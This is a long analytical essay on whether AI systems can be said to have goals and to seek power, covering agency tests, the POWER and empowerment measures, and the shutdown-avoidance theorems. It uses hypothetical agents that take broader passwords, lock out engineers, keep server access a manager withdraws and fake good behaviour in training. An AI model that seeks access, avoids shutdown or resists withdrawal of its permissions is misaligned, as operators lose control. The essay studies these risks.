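Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) argues that beliefs and desires are patterns that really exist in behaviour, whether or not anyone notices them. He was answering critics who took him to mean that goals are a convenient fiction. He counts a pattern as real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Groups of cells called gliders move diagonally across the grid, and an observer who knows about gliders can predict where one will be in a hundred steps without calculating each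 cell. A large enough grid can contain a working chess computer, and an observer who knows chess could predict what vast numbers of its cells will do by working out the best move.

On this view, a claim about power-seeking such as "the agent is seeking network access" is a hypothesis that competes with others. It predicts that the agent will look for another way in if someone blocks the first, and that it will keep a password after the repair is finished, while "the agent misread its instructions" predicts neither. Ascribing the goal is justified if it predicts the agent's behaviour better than the rival hypotheses do. Carlsmith's standard of being close enough to a planner works in much the same way.

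### Two hypotheses about ten passwords

Suppose a language-model agent carries out ten repairs, and each time it finds a list of two passwords. Either would let it finish the repair, but one gives access to much more of the network. The goal hypothesis is that the agent picks the password that gives more access, and the fixed-rule hypothesis is that it picks the first one listed. Under both hypotheses, the agent has a 10% chance of picking the other password on each repair.

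In the first eight jobs, the broader password happens to come first. In the last two, it comes second. The agent picks the broader password all ten times. The probability of these choices under each hypothesis is:

goal: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

fixed rule: 0.9^8 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.0043

The choices are 81 times as probable under the goal hypothesis as under the fixed rule. All of that difference comes from the last two jobs, because the choices on the other eight were equally probable under both. An observer who started by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 99% confident in the goal hypothesis. One who started by thinking the fixed rule nine times as likely should be 90% confident in the goal hypothesis.

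A fixed rule that the agent picks the first password except on jobs nine and ten fits all ten choices, but only because its exceptions are copied from the results. It would need a new exception for every later choice it failed to predict. A better rule is that the agent picks any password with "admin" in its name. If the broader passwords all had that label, this rule fits the ten choices as well as the goal does. To test which explanation is right, a researcher could put the label on a password that opens little and let the agent read a file that explains what each password opens. An agent that wants access should then choose a broader password instead.

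### Formal tests of agency

Researchers have turned comparisons of this kind into formal definitions. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define a device as a system that an observer describes directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An agent is a system that an observer describes by the function it optimises. The same system can have both descriptions, so the test is which one makes its behaviour more probable. If the observer starts with even odds:

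probability of being an agent = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the behaviour averaged over many possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over many possible input-output rules.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each goal was to reach one of the balloons. The rules could use only the triangle's last move and the contents of the square in front of it. The scores below are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

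| What the triangle does | Score as a device | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Changes balloons midway, if the agent may change goals | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Changes balloons midway, if the agent may have only one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |

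The straight path to the balloon is about 940 times as probable under the goal descriptions as under the rules. The inefficient path still counts as an agent's, so the test doesn't require perfect rationality. The last two rows matter most for the objection about coherence. A system that changes goals looks like an agent only if the observer allows for such changes; otherwise it looks like a device. Each change makes the goal description less probable, so the system still looks like an agent only if it changes goals rarely.

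MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by supposing that the system is optimising that function. To calculate this, they consider every level of success the system could have at the goal, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. They then use whichever level predicts the system best:

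goal-directedness = average log-probability under the best goal model − average log-probability under chance

Imagine a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal model assigns its moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing would give −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. When there are several decisions, their scores add up.

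A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. By this measure, a system that reliably gave up access would be as goal-directed as one that reliably took it, so a test for power-seeking would have to check separately whether the system takes access or gives it up.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result that helps detect instrumental goals. If a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. Suppose an agent can affect a company's sales only through the network access it obtains. An observer could then find that the agent is steering towards a certain level of access without knowing its goal for sales. But this behaviour wouldn't show whether access was its final goal or only a means.

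This measure's main weakness here is that it compares a goal with chance but not with other explanations. For example, an agent that just picked the first password on the list would have had the highest possible score for seeking access after the first eight repairs.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) avoids this problem by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe exactly can block the water as well as a plumber could, but it isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

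Their main example is another mouse, on ice. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), compared with 30% for going left. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it's usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, the location of the cheese was a reason for its choice. By repeating such experiments on each part of a system, Kenton and colleagues can work out which parts make decisions and what those decisions are for.

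Another weakness of this test is that someone must say in advance which variables describe how the world works and which describe particular events. MacDermott and colleagues show that one can draw essentially the same mouse with or without that distinction, and that the procedure finds an agent only when the distinction is included.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

One objection to the predictive approach is that it attributes goals too easily. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted this and treated the thermostat as about the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. But Orseau and colleagues point out that "if it's too cold, turn on the heating" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature" and predicts the same things, so the goal adds nothing to the description. Kenton and colleagues go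 further and conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known the heater would cool the room.

The approach would be uninformative if goals could refer to anything. Any deterministic system gets the top score on MacDermott's measure if the goal may refer to the system's own actions, which is Shah's point about the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend scoring goals about outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up. They note that scoring a language model on a goal about the text it produces wouldn't reveal much.

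The opposite worry is that a system might pass these tests without thinking. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a lookup table that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. The machine would seem intelligent but would only be retrieving answers its programmers had worked out.

The usual reply is that no such table could exist, because with 30 possible inputs at each of 20 turns, it would need more than 10^29 entries. A system small enough to build has to produce its behaviour in some more compact way, but this need not involve explicit planning. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo that suggests moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

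Theoretical work on adaptation also suggests that the table contains more than it seems to. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers a doctor who changes treatments as the diseases in a population change. An observer can reconstruct how the diseases are causally related from these changes alone, usually even if the doctor makes some mistakes. A table that adapted equally well would have to contain the same information, spread across its entries.

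A lookup table that always had an effective response to attempts to switch it off would be as hard to switch off as a system that plans. Someone who thinks goals require thought can still insist that the table has no goals, but that objection matters more for whether the machine has a mind than for whether it's dangerous.

### When observers disagree

Two observers can ascribe different goals to the same system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. They raise the same difficulty for a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its server. Since several descriptions of a system can each predict its behavior well, they conclude that measures of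 goal-directedness capture how well the system fits the model someone has chosen for it, rather than an objective property.

Dennett had already accepted much of this. In *Real Patterns* he allowed that two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, with no deeper fact to settle which was right. One observer might prefer a simple description that often predicts wrongly, while the other prefers a more complicated one that makes fewer errors.

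In practice, observers can settle many of these disagreements by experiment. If one observer thinks the network agent wants access to this company's computers and another thinks it wants access to any computers, they can give it a job at a different company. If no experiment could distinguish their descriptions, nobody planning for the agent's behaviour needs to choose between them. The disagreement is harder to resolve when the deciding experiment is possible but too dangerous to run.

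The danger a system poses doesn't depend on who is describing it, even if its goals do. Suppose an agent changes every password on a server and locks out an engineer. She remains locked out however anyone describes the agent. What the agent *would* do if she tried to disconnect it is also a fact about the agent, and a good description of its goals summarizes facts like that.

Estimates of the danger do depend on the observer, but only because observers have different evidence, as with weather forecasts. Someone who saw only the first eight password choices has less reason to worry than someone who saw all ten. A poor description can also lead to poor precautions. A security team that believed the system followed the fixed rule might reorder the passwords and consider the problem solved.

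### What does ChatGPT want?

Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it does. The system doesn't have to be conscious, or even especially intelligent. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss what this view implies for language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took the same approach in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). An interpretationist has to compare possible answers by what they predict. If ChatGPT wanted above all to continue text as it would have continued on the internet, it should often answer an insult with another insult. If it wants to be helpful, it should usually stay polite and return to the user's question. It usually does, so helpfulness is the better of the two hypotheses. Attributing a desire for power to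 ChatGPT would likewise be justified only if it predicted choices that a desire to be helpful does not.

Interpretationists also have to say what has the desire, which Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open. *Tools agents and sycophantic things* proposes treating each conversation as a separate subject. People who say that a chatbot "wants" something would then be predicting the rest of one conversation, without implying that any self persists into the next. Goals are easier to ascribe on this view, although each ascription predicts less.

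### New situations

The most serious objection is that a goal may fit everything a system has done so far but fail to predict what it does when circumstances change. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. Assuming that the agents wanted the coin predicted their behaviour very well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

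MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has this problem, because it scores behaviour only in the situations that arise. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the grid. Kenton and colleagues test for adaptation directly. By their definition, most systems trained by reinforcement learning aren't agents once training ends, because their behaviour is fixed and wouldn't adapt to a change in what their actions do. The training process would adapt, so it counts as an agent. A language model is a less clear case, because its weights are also fixed, but if someone tells it that the "delete" command now copies files, it can change its plan within the same conversation.

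An interpretationist can reply that ascribing a goal was always a claim about how a system would behave in new situations. "It wants the coin" was a reasonable hypothesis that turned out to be false, and "it wants to reach the end of the level" predicts better. This reply works well for video games but less well for power-seeking, because the situations that matter most are those in which a system could really take control, and nobody can safely test those. The intentional stance works well on people partly because we already know roughly what they want, and we have much less background knowledge about a new kind of neural network.

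Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying AI systems in realistic simulations, much as pilots train in simulators. Researchers could then test whether a behaviour persists, and they wouldn't have to decide what the system wants. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this works only if the simulation resembles real life, and that it would have to keep up with changes in how people use AI. A system that can tell it's in a simulation may also behave differently there.

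### Looking inside

A realist about goals holds that a system has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents the outcome and helps cause its behaviour, even if describing it as having that goal predicts its behaviour well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Finding a state that represents a goal would help observers in new situations, because they could see what a system was aiming at before it acted. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses the hope that researchers will learn a system's goals and plans by examining its internal states.

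There is already good evidence that internal patterns affect what a model does. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how closely it is playing its usual character, the helpful assistant. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from that character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activity within a safe range along this direction reduced the problem. Changing the pattern changes the behaviour, so the pattern is more than an observer's label. However, it corresponds to a character rather than a goal.

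A model may also represent a desire that belongs to someone else. Anthropic gives the example of a model that continues a story about Linda, who wants a colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To write the next sentence well, the model has to represent what each of them wants, although it doesn't want the job itself. A researcher who found a representation of wanting the job inside the model would still have to show that it guides the model's own choices.

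A common way to look for a belief, desire or intention in a model is to check whether an internal state does what one is supposed to do. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of looking inside models are too fragile for this, and that the work needs a basis in behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard add that systems with the same goal may represent it in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. This shows that a goal need not be obvious from the raw weights. It's weak evidence about large models, though, because the networks were tiny and researchers usually study a model's activity while it runs.

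#### The attack on goal realism

In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised what they called goal realism. They were replying to the argument that a trained AI system probably has a goal that leads it to fake good behaviour during training, because far more possible goals would do that than would lead it to behave well sincerely. In their view, this argument treats a goal as a separate part of the system, which training could have replaced with any of a huge number of others without changing the rest. They saw little reason to expect training to produce such a part, and preferred to treat goals as a way of summarising behaviour.

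Some systems have something like a slot for a goal. If a programmer reverses the scores that a conventional chess engine gives to positions, the engine will search just as hard for ways to lose. The instructions to a language-model agent work a little like this, since a user can change the objective and leave everything else alone. Whether training creates another slot inside the model is an empirical question. If it doesn't, counting possible goals is a poor way to estimate what a model will do. But with or without a slot, a model could still behave badly in new situations, as the agents that ran past the coin did.

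### The four test cases

If a system has goals only when describing it that way helps predict what it does, a forest fire has none. Fuel, wind and slope predict how the fire spreads, and adding that it wants to reach the next valley doesn't improve the prediction. Assuming such a goal would even lead to mistakes, because a fire never leaves a dry hillside unburned in order to reach a larger forest later.

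The design stance suits an ordinary computer virus, because someone who has read its code can predict which machines it will infect and which antivirus programs it will disable. The virus alone doesn't pass Kenton's test, since it would go on copying itself even if that stopped helping it to spread. But its author might adapt, so the virus and its author together could pass, just as the thermostat and its designers do.

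The intentional stance predicts a chess engine's moves very well. The engine seeks power on the board, but only as a means to winning, since it will sacrifice its queen for a checkmate. Someone who assumed it wanted as many pieces as possible would fail to predict that sacrifice. However, attributing the goal of winning to the engine predicts nothing outside the game.

Whether the language-model agent has a goal of gaining wider access depends on the run. Suppose in one of the runs where it takes an administrator's password, someone cancels the password, and the agent looks for another way into the network. The goal predicts that run better than a habit of using any password it finds. Whether the goal also describes the agent across all its runs depends on how briefly we can describe when it appears. "It seeks wider access when the deadline is short" would be a real pattern, even though the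 agent leaves the network alone the rest of the time. If describing when it appears required a separate exception for almost every job, the goal would belong at most to individual runs.

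## Can power be measured without knowing what a system wants?

People who disagree about what a system wants may still agree about how much it could do. A password that opens every computer in a company gives its holder more options than one that opens a single folder, whatever the holder's purpose. Researchers have turned this idea into formulas that depend on the environment and the available actions, but not on the system's goal. They have also proved theorems about when systems would move towards positions of greater power, but those theorems make assumptions about the system.

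### Two measures and one small example

Suppose a system can move left or right. Left takes it to an end state, where it stays forever. Right takes it to a junction, where it chooses one of three other end states.

We can compare the two positions by averaging over many different goals. Each goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number for how good it is by that goal's standards. If the rewards of the four end states are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the left end state is worth 1/2 on average. The best of the junction's three end states is worth 3/4 on average, because the largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1).

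Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this calculation into a measure they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the system's position, R is a reward function drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses, and R(s) is the reward for s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that any course of action from s could earn under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because a system can't change where it already is. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

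If the left end state has reward r, a system that stays there earns r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves r, which averages 1/2, so that is the state's POWER. At the junction, the same steps leave the highest reward among the three end states, which averages 3/4, so the junction's POWER is 3/4.

Moving right is also best for three quarters of reward functions, if the system cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are on the right.

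An older measure, empowerment, doesn't use rewards at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, asked what a sugary spot does for a bacterium that high status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Their answer was that each gives its owner more control over what happens next, and they measured control as an amount of information:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the system's sensors register after those n steps, and I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information S gives about A. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the system could do, not what it usually does. In the left end state, the sensors register the same thing whatever the system does, so its empowerment is 0. At the junction, the system can choose each end state a third of the time and its sensors show which one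 it chose, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

A later introduction, *Empowerment* (2013), describes the measure as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly" influence the world. Changing the junction shows what difference these two conditions make:

| Position | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Left end state | 0.5 | 0 |
| Junction | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| Junction where each choice works 80% of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other two end states at random | 0.675 | 0.66 |
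| Junction where the system's sensors can't tell the end states apart | 0.75 | 0 |
| Junction where chance picks the end state | 0.5 | 0 |

The two measures disagree about the junction with poor sensors. Likewise, a system that could shut down a distant power station but never detect the result would have no empowerment over it, even though it could leave a city without electricity. POWER is therefore closer to what worries people about AI. Turner and colleagues also point out that empowerment depends on an arbitrary choice of n, and that in some environments it never converges as n grows.

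However, POWER depends on which reward functions the researcher includes. If they all rewarded only the left end state, that dead end would have more POWER than the junction. But the system need not have any of the goals the researcher imagines. A robot that chooses by rolling dice has as much POWER at the junction as a careful planner.

This may seem to overstate the robot's power. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could pick the winning numbers, but we wouldn't say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version of POWER, which uses the best course of action the system knows for each reward function instead of the best possible one. By this measure, the robot scores 1/2 at the junction, while a system that knows how to reach two of the three end states scores 2/3. A system still doesn't need a goal of its own to score well, but it has to be able to act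 differently when given different goals.

Both measures also require someone to specify the system's possible actions. A forest fire has only one possible action, so its empowerment is zero no matter how much it burns.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to positions with more POWER. By this definition, a robot that moves right because of a coin toss has sought POWER if moving right leads to such positions. Their theorems are about optimal behavior for most reward functions, rather than accidental moves like this one.

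Any four different rewards, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to the left end state in six of them and to one of the junction's end states in the other 18, so moving right is best three times as often as moving left. The count is the same even if the rewards aren't evenly spread.

The general theorem covers larger environments. Suppose the options that follow one move include a copy of the options that follow another, identical except for how the states are labelled. Then, under some further conditions, the first move is best for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. A related result is that if shutdown is an end state and the system could settle in other states instead, avoiding shutdown maximises long-run average reward under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, running into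 a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures.

Turner and colleagues' definition of POWER does not guarantee that the best move always leads to more POWER. In their counterexample, one move leads to a position with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a position with a POWER of 2/3. The first position gives access to everything the second does and more, but going there is a detour for most goals, so that move is the best choice only a third of the time.

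These theorems assume a finite number of states, a system that can see which state it is in, and rewards that depend only on the state. They also assume that the system acts optimally for a single reward function, which is the most demanding kind of agency and the most important assumption for the objection about coherence. Turner and colleagues say that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose rewards at random. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

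### Systems that don't maximise anything

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the counting argument needs a retargetable decision procedure, not an optimal agent. A procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings can change the outcome it chooses. The setting might be a reward function or an arbitrary number.

In the example with four end states, suppose a setting makes the procedure choose the left one. If the setting is a list of rewards, we can swap the left end state's reward with that of any one of the three end states on the right. The three possible swaps give three new settings, or partners, each of which makes the procedure choose an end state on the right. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every setting that leads left has three such partners, and no two settings share a partner, then at least three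 times as many settings lead right as lead left.

Their examples include some simple procedures. One takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death in Pac-Man only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks an outcome at random. Neither pursues a goal in any ordinary sense, yet both usually keep Pac-Man alive. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because no setting makes it choose anything else.

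However, these procedures choose among *outcomes*, and something then has to bring about the chosen outcome. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. In the example, a system that picks one of the four end states at random and goes there will move right 75% of the time, while one that picks its first move at random will move right 50% of the time. So the theorem doesn't require a stable goal or consistent preferences, but it does require a system that can bring about whatever outcome it picks.

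Some learning methods are easier than others to retarget by changing the rewards. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning method called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could make it seek treasure in the others. A later method, Go-Explore, could explore much more of the game. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable methods will generally be easier to retarget and will therefore produce power-seeking systems for more of their settings.

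Even then, the theorem is about the range of systems a training process could produce, not about any one of them. A company might be able to train an AI system for thousands of different purposes, but the one it actually trains might shut down whenever someone asks.

### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, came closer to describing an actual trained system. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the system's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For the agents that learned to run to the end of a level, where the coin always was during training, this set includes both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end.

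They then imagined the system in a new situation where it could either shut down or carry on. The system never experienced any of the states it might reach from there during training, so rearranging their rewards doesn't affect how well a goal fits its training. If shutting down is best under one such goal, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the system could keep returning to, because the system can collect the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and one of those other states makes carrying on best, since the system can then collect the higher reward repeatedly.

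If there are n states the system could return to often enough, each goal that favours shutdown is matched by n others that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the system to avoid shutdown. That is at least 75% with three such states and at least 99% with 99.

This result requires more goal-directedness than Turner and Tadepalli's. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the system learns a goal in training and that this goal is equally likely to be any goal in the compatible set. They also assume that the system cares enough about the future and that no reward is negative. Without that last condition, a system might prefer shutdown to an endless series of bad outcomes. They list all of these as simplifying assumptions for later work to relax or test.

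A system whose goal changed with the wording of a request wouldn't fit this model. One could apply the model to each conversation separately, but only if the system pursued a single goal throughout that conversation.

### From most goals to actual systems

Thorstad argues that we can't learn much from such counts about how a system will behave, because it acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her might value these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person was close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would make most rearrangements favour a crime without making a crime any more likely.

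Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by leaving out goals that don't fit the system's training. But they still treat the remaining goals as equally likely, and training may make some of them more likely than others. For instance, a language model trained on a lot of text about why people object to theft may be more likely to learn some goals than others that fit its training equally well.

The counts also depend on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that a system can move between but never leave. If the left move in the example led to nine Dreamland states instead of the one shutdown state, the best of the 12 states would be on the left three quarters of the time. The theorem would then imply that most systems would go to Dreamland. Accepting this would give developers an easy way to make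 AI systems safe. If we object that a system would treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, we can't rely on counting states in the original argument either.

A defender could reply that real futures differ in ways that matter to many goals, whereas ways of counting sheep don't. This is plausible, but it relies on information about which goals systems are likely to have, and the theorems were supposed to work without that information.

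In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what it would be rational for a superintelligent agent with random desires to do. In any one-off decision between two acts, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the 3-to-1 result because the system in that example makes another choice at the junction. If chance picked the end state, moving right would be better for only half of reward functions. The advantage comes from being able to choose later, not from the number of possible outcomes.

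Gallow accepts that random desires produce a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's current desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rationality requires preserving them. But he finds no general bias towards gaining resources or surviving. More options take longer to think about, and having more of them than others can cause resentment. If a system wants to fetch milk as quickly as possible, building up a stock of computers first would only delay it.

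Gallow also lets the agent care about how an outcome comes about. Turner and colleagues' rewards depend only on the state, so a system values an end state equally whether or not it fought off its operators to reach it. An agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to stop calculating to seize more hardware. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it. Such preferences would make predictions less certain, but they wouldn't necessarily remove the overall tendency to seek power.

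#### When one position is more powerful than another

Tarsney tries to save part of the argument by comparing positions directly. One position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent achieve every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some more. Survival roughly meets this definition, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Tarsney proves that an expected-utility maximiser with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If that position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will even accept a small risk to reach it.

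But real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict such choices for every kind of random goal. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four, for example, one position might let an agent rule out one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. Another might let it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

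An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome prefers the first position, where it is sure to avoid it, to the second, where it has a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. With independent, evenly spread rewards, both positions have a POWER of exactly 0.6, so POWER doesn't predict either agent's choice.

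Tarsney thinks this problem matters less for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would want such power, unless they already expected to do very well or pursuing it would mean giving up too much. He expects power to be a poorer guide to what agents will do in a world where many of them hold one another in check. He also notes that the exact probability may not matter much for safety, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

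These arguments also assume that the agent's goals won't change, and they don't establish that it would take power away from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of deferential friends ordering a pizza, where each would accept any toppings another suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. Thorstad adds that an agent could want to be in a stronger position to save the whales. So concluding that an agent would disempower humans requires a separate argument that its goals conflict with ours and that it would pursue them far enough to disempower us.

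The measures remain useful without any of these assumptions. For example, a security team could record which computers a language-model agent can control before and after each repair, and calculate whether the agent is gaining power without deciding whether it wants anything. But to predict whether the agent will gain more power on its next job, the team would need more evidence, such as what the agent did on similar jobs, what it is aiming at, or what its training rewarded.

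## Can power-seeking be defined as a behavioural tendency?

A system could be defined as power-seeking if, over a stated range of situations, its actions raise or preserve its power more than a stated baseline would. A security team could apply this definition using records of which computers an agent controls before and after each repair. The definition doesn't refer to goals, so an incoherent system can meet it as easily as a coherent one. But it describes a pattern without explaining it, so it gives little basis for predicting what the system will do outside the stated range.

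The tendency can be written as a number:

tendency = average over situations of (power after the system acts − power after the baseline acts)

Suppose a language-model agent carries out ten repairs, each requiring access to one computer. It controls only that computer after seven of the repairs and 41 computers after the other three, an average of 13. An engineer who took only the necessary access would control one, so the agent's tendency is 12 extra computers per repair.

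### Situations, baseline and measure

That result depends on which repairs the team includes. Suppose four of the ten had short deadlines, and the agent took wider access in three of those four. It gained an average of 30 extra computers per repair when the deadline was short and zero otherwise. A company that sets short deadlines for one repair in ten should therefore expect about three extra computers per repair, not 12. The range of situations also has to include some in which someone tries to take power away from the agent. Otherwise an agent that never gains any access but refuses to give up what it has would look harmless.

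The baseline removes power that the system would have gained whatever it did. If a clerical error gives the agent a second server, the baseline includes one too, so they cancel out. The baseline also determines how much power counts as normal. If human contractors usually finish a repair with control of six computers, the agent's tendency relative to them is seven. Relative to a program that uses every password it finds and ends up with 50 computers, its tendency is −37, so a careless choice of baseline can hide a serious problem.

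A simple count of computers gives a printer the same weight as a payroll server. Measures such as POWER and empowerment avoid this by measuring what the system could do with its access. If the team checks only at the end, an agent that takes administrator access, copies some files and gives the access back scores zero. An average can also hide rare disasters, because an agent that takes 12 extra computers in every repair has the same average as one that takes 12,000 in one repair out of 1,000.

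Measuring only the power a system ends up with would miss failed attempts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes propensity (a system's tendency to attempt something) from capability (its ability to do it). An agent that keeps entering wrong passwords has a propensity to gain access but lacks the capability. The team can include such cases by counting acts that would have increased the agent's power if they had worked. This is easy for login attempts on computers unrelated to the repair. It's harder for a flattering email to a manager, which might be an attempt to gain influence or just politeness, because deciding which it is again requires asking what the agent was trying to do.

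With these choices made, the definition gives a verdict on each of the four test cases:

| Case | Situations | Baseline | Power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fire | Dry woodland | A fire that stays the same size | No, unless burning land counts as power |
| Computer virus | Networks it can infect | A program that stays where someone installed it | Yes |
| Chess engine | Ordinary chess positions | Random legal moves | Yes, but only on the board |
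| Language-model agent | Repairs with short deadlines | An engineer who takes only the necessary access | Yes |

Whether a system counts as power-seeking can depend on the chosen baseline and situations. The chess engine doesn't seek power relative to an equally strong engine, and in positions where it should sacrifice its queen, it gives up more power than a random player usually would.

The behavioural definition differs most clearly from Carlsmith's in counting the virus as power-seeking, since Carlsmith's excludes anything that doesn't plan. A network administrator has good reason to prefer the behavioural definition here, because the virus takes over machines whether or not it has goals. But calling the virus "power-seeking" in this sense is not evidence that it adapts, so the administrator shouldn't infer from the label that it will invent a new way in when someone blocks the old one.

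### An argument without goals

Arguments about future AI systems need predictions about situations that nobody has observed. In a footnote to his 2021 report, Carlsmith sketches a way to make such a prediction without mentioning goals, and thanks Paul Christiano for discussion of it:

1. A system behaves in ways that promote a certain type of outcome across a wide range of complex circumstances.
2. We should expect this behaviour to generalise to a new circumstance.
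3. In the new circumstance, power-seeking would promote that type of outcome.
4. Therefore, we should expect power-seeking there.

Suppose an agent has kept a company's website running through hundreds of equipment failures and traffic surges. Its manager then decides to withdraw its server access just before a sale, although nobody else knows how to keep the site up. Holding on to its access would keep the site running, so the agent will do that if its behaviour generalises to this case.

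The argument now relies on its second premise where the standard argument relied on goals. An agent that wants the website to stay up has a reason to deal with any threat to it, including new ones. A record of past repairs doesn't show that an agent has such a reason, because an agent with the same record could have learned a separate response to each kind of equipment failure and have no response to a manager withdrawing its access.

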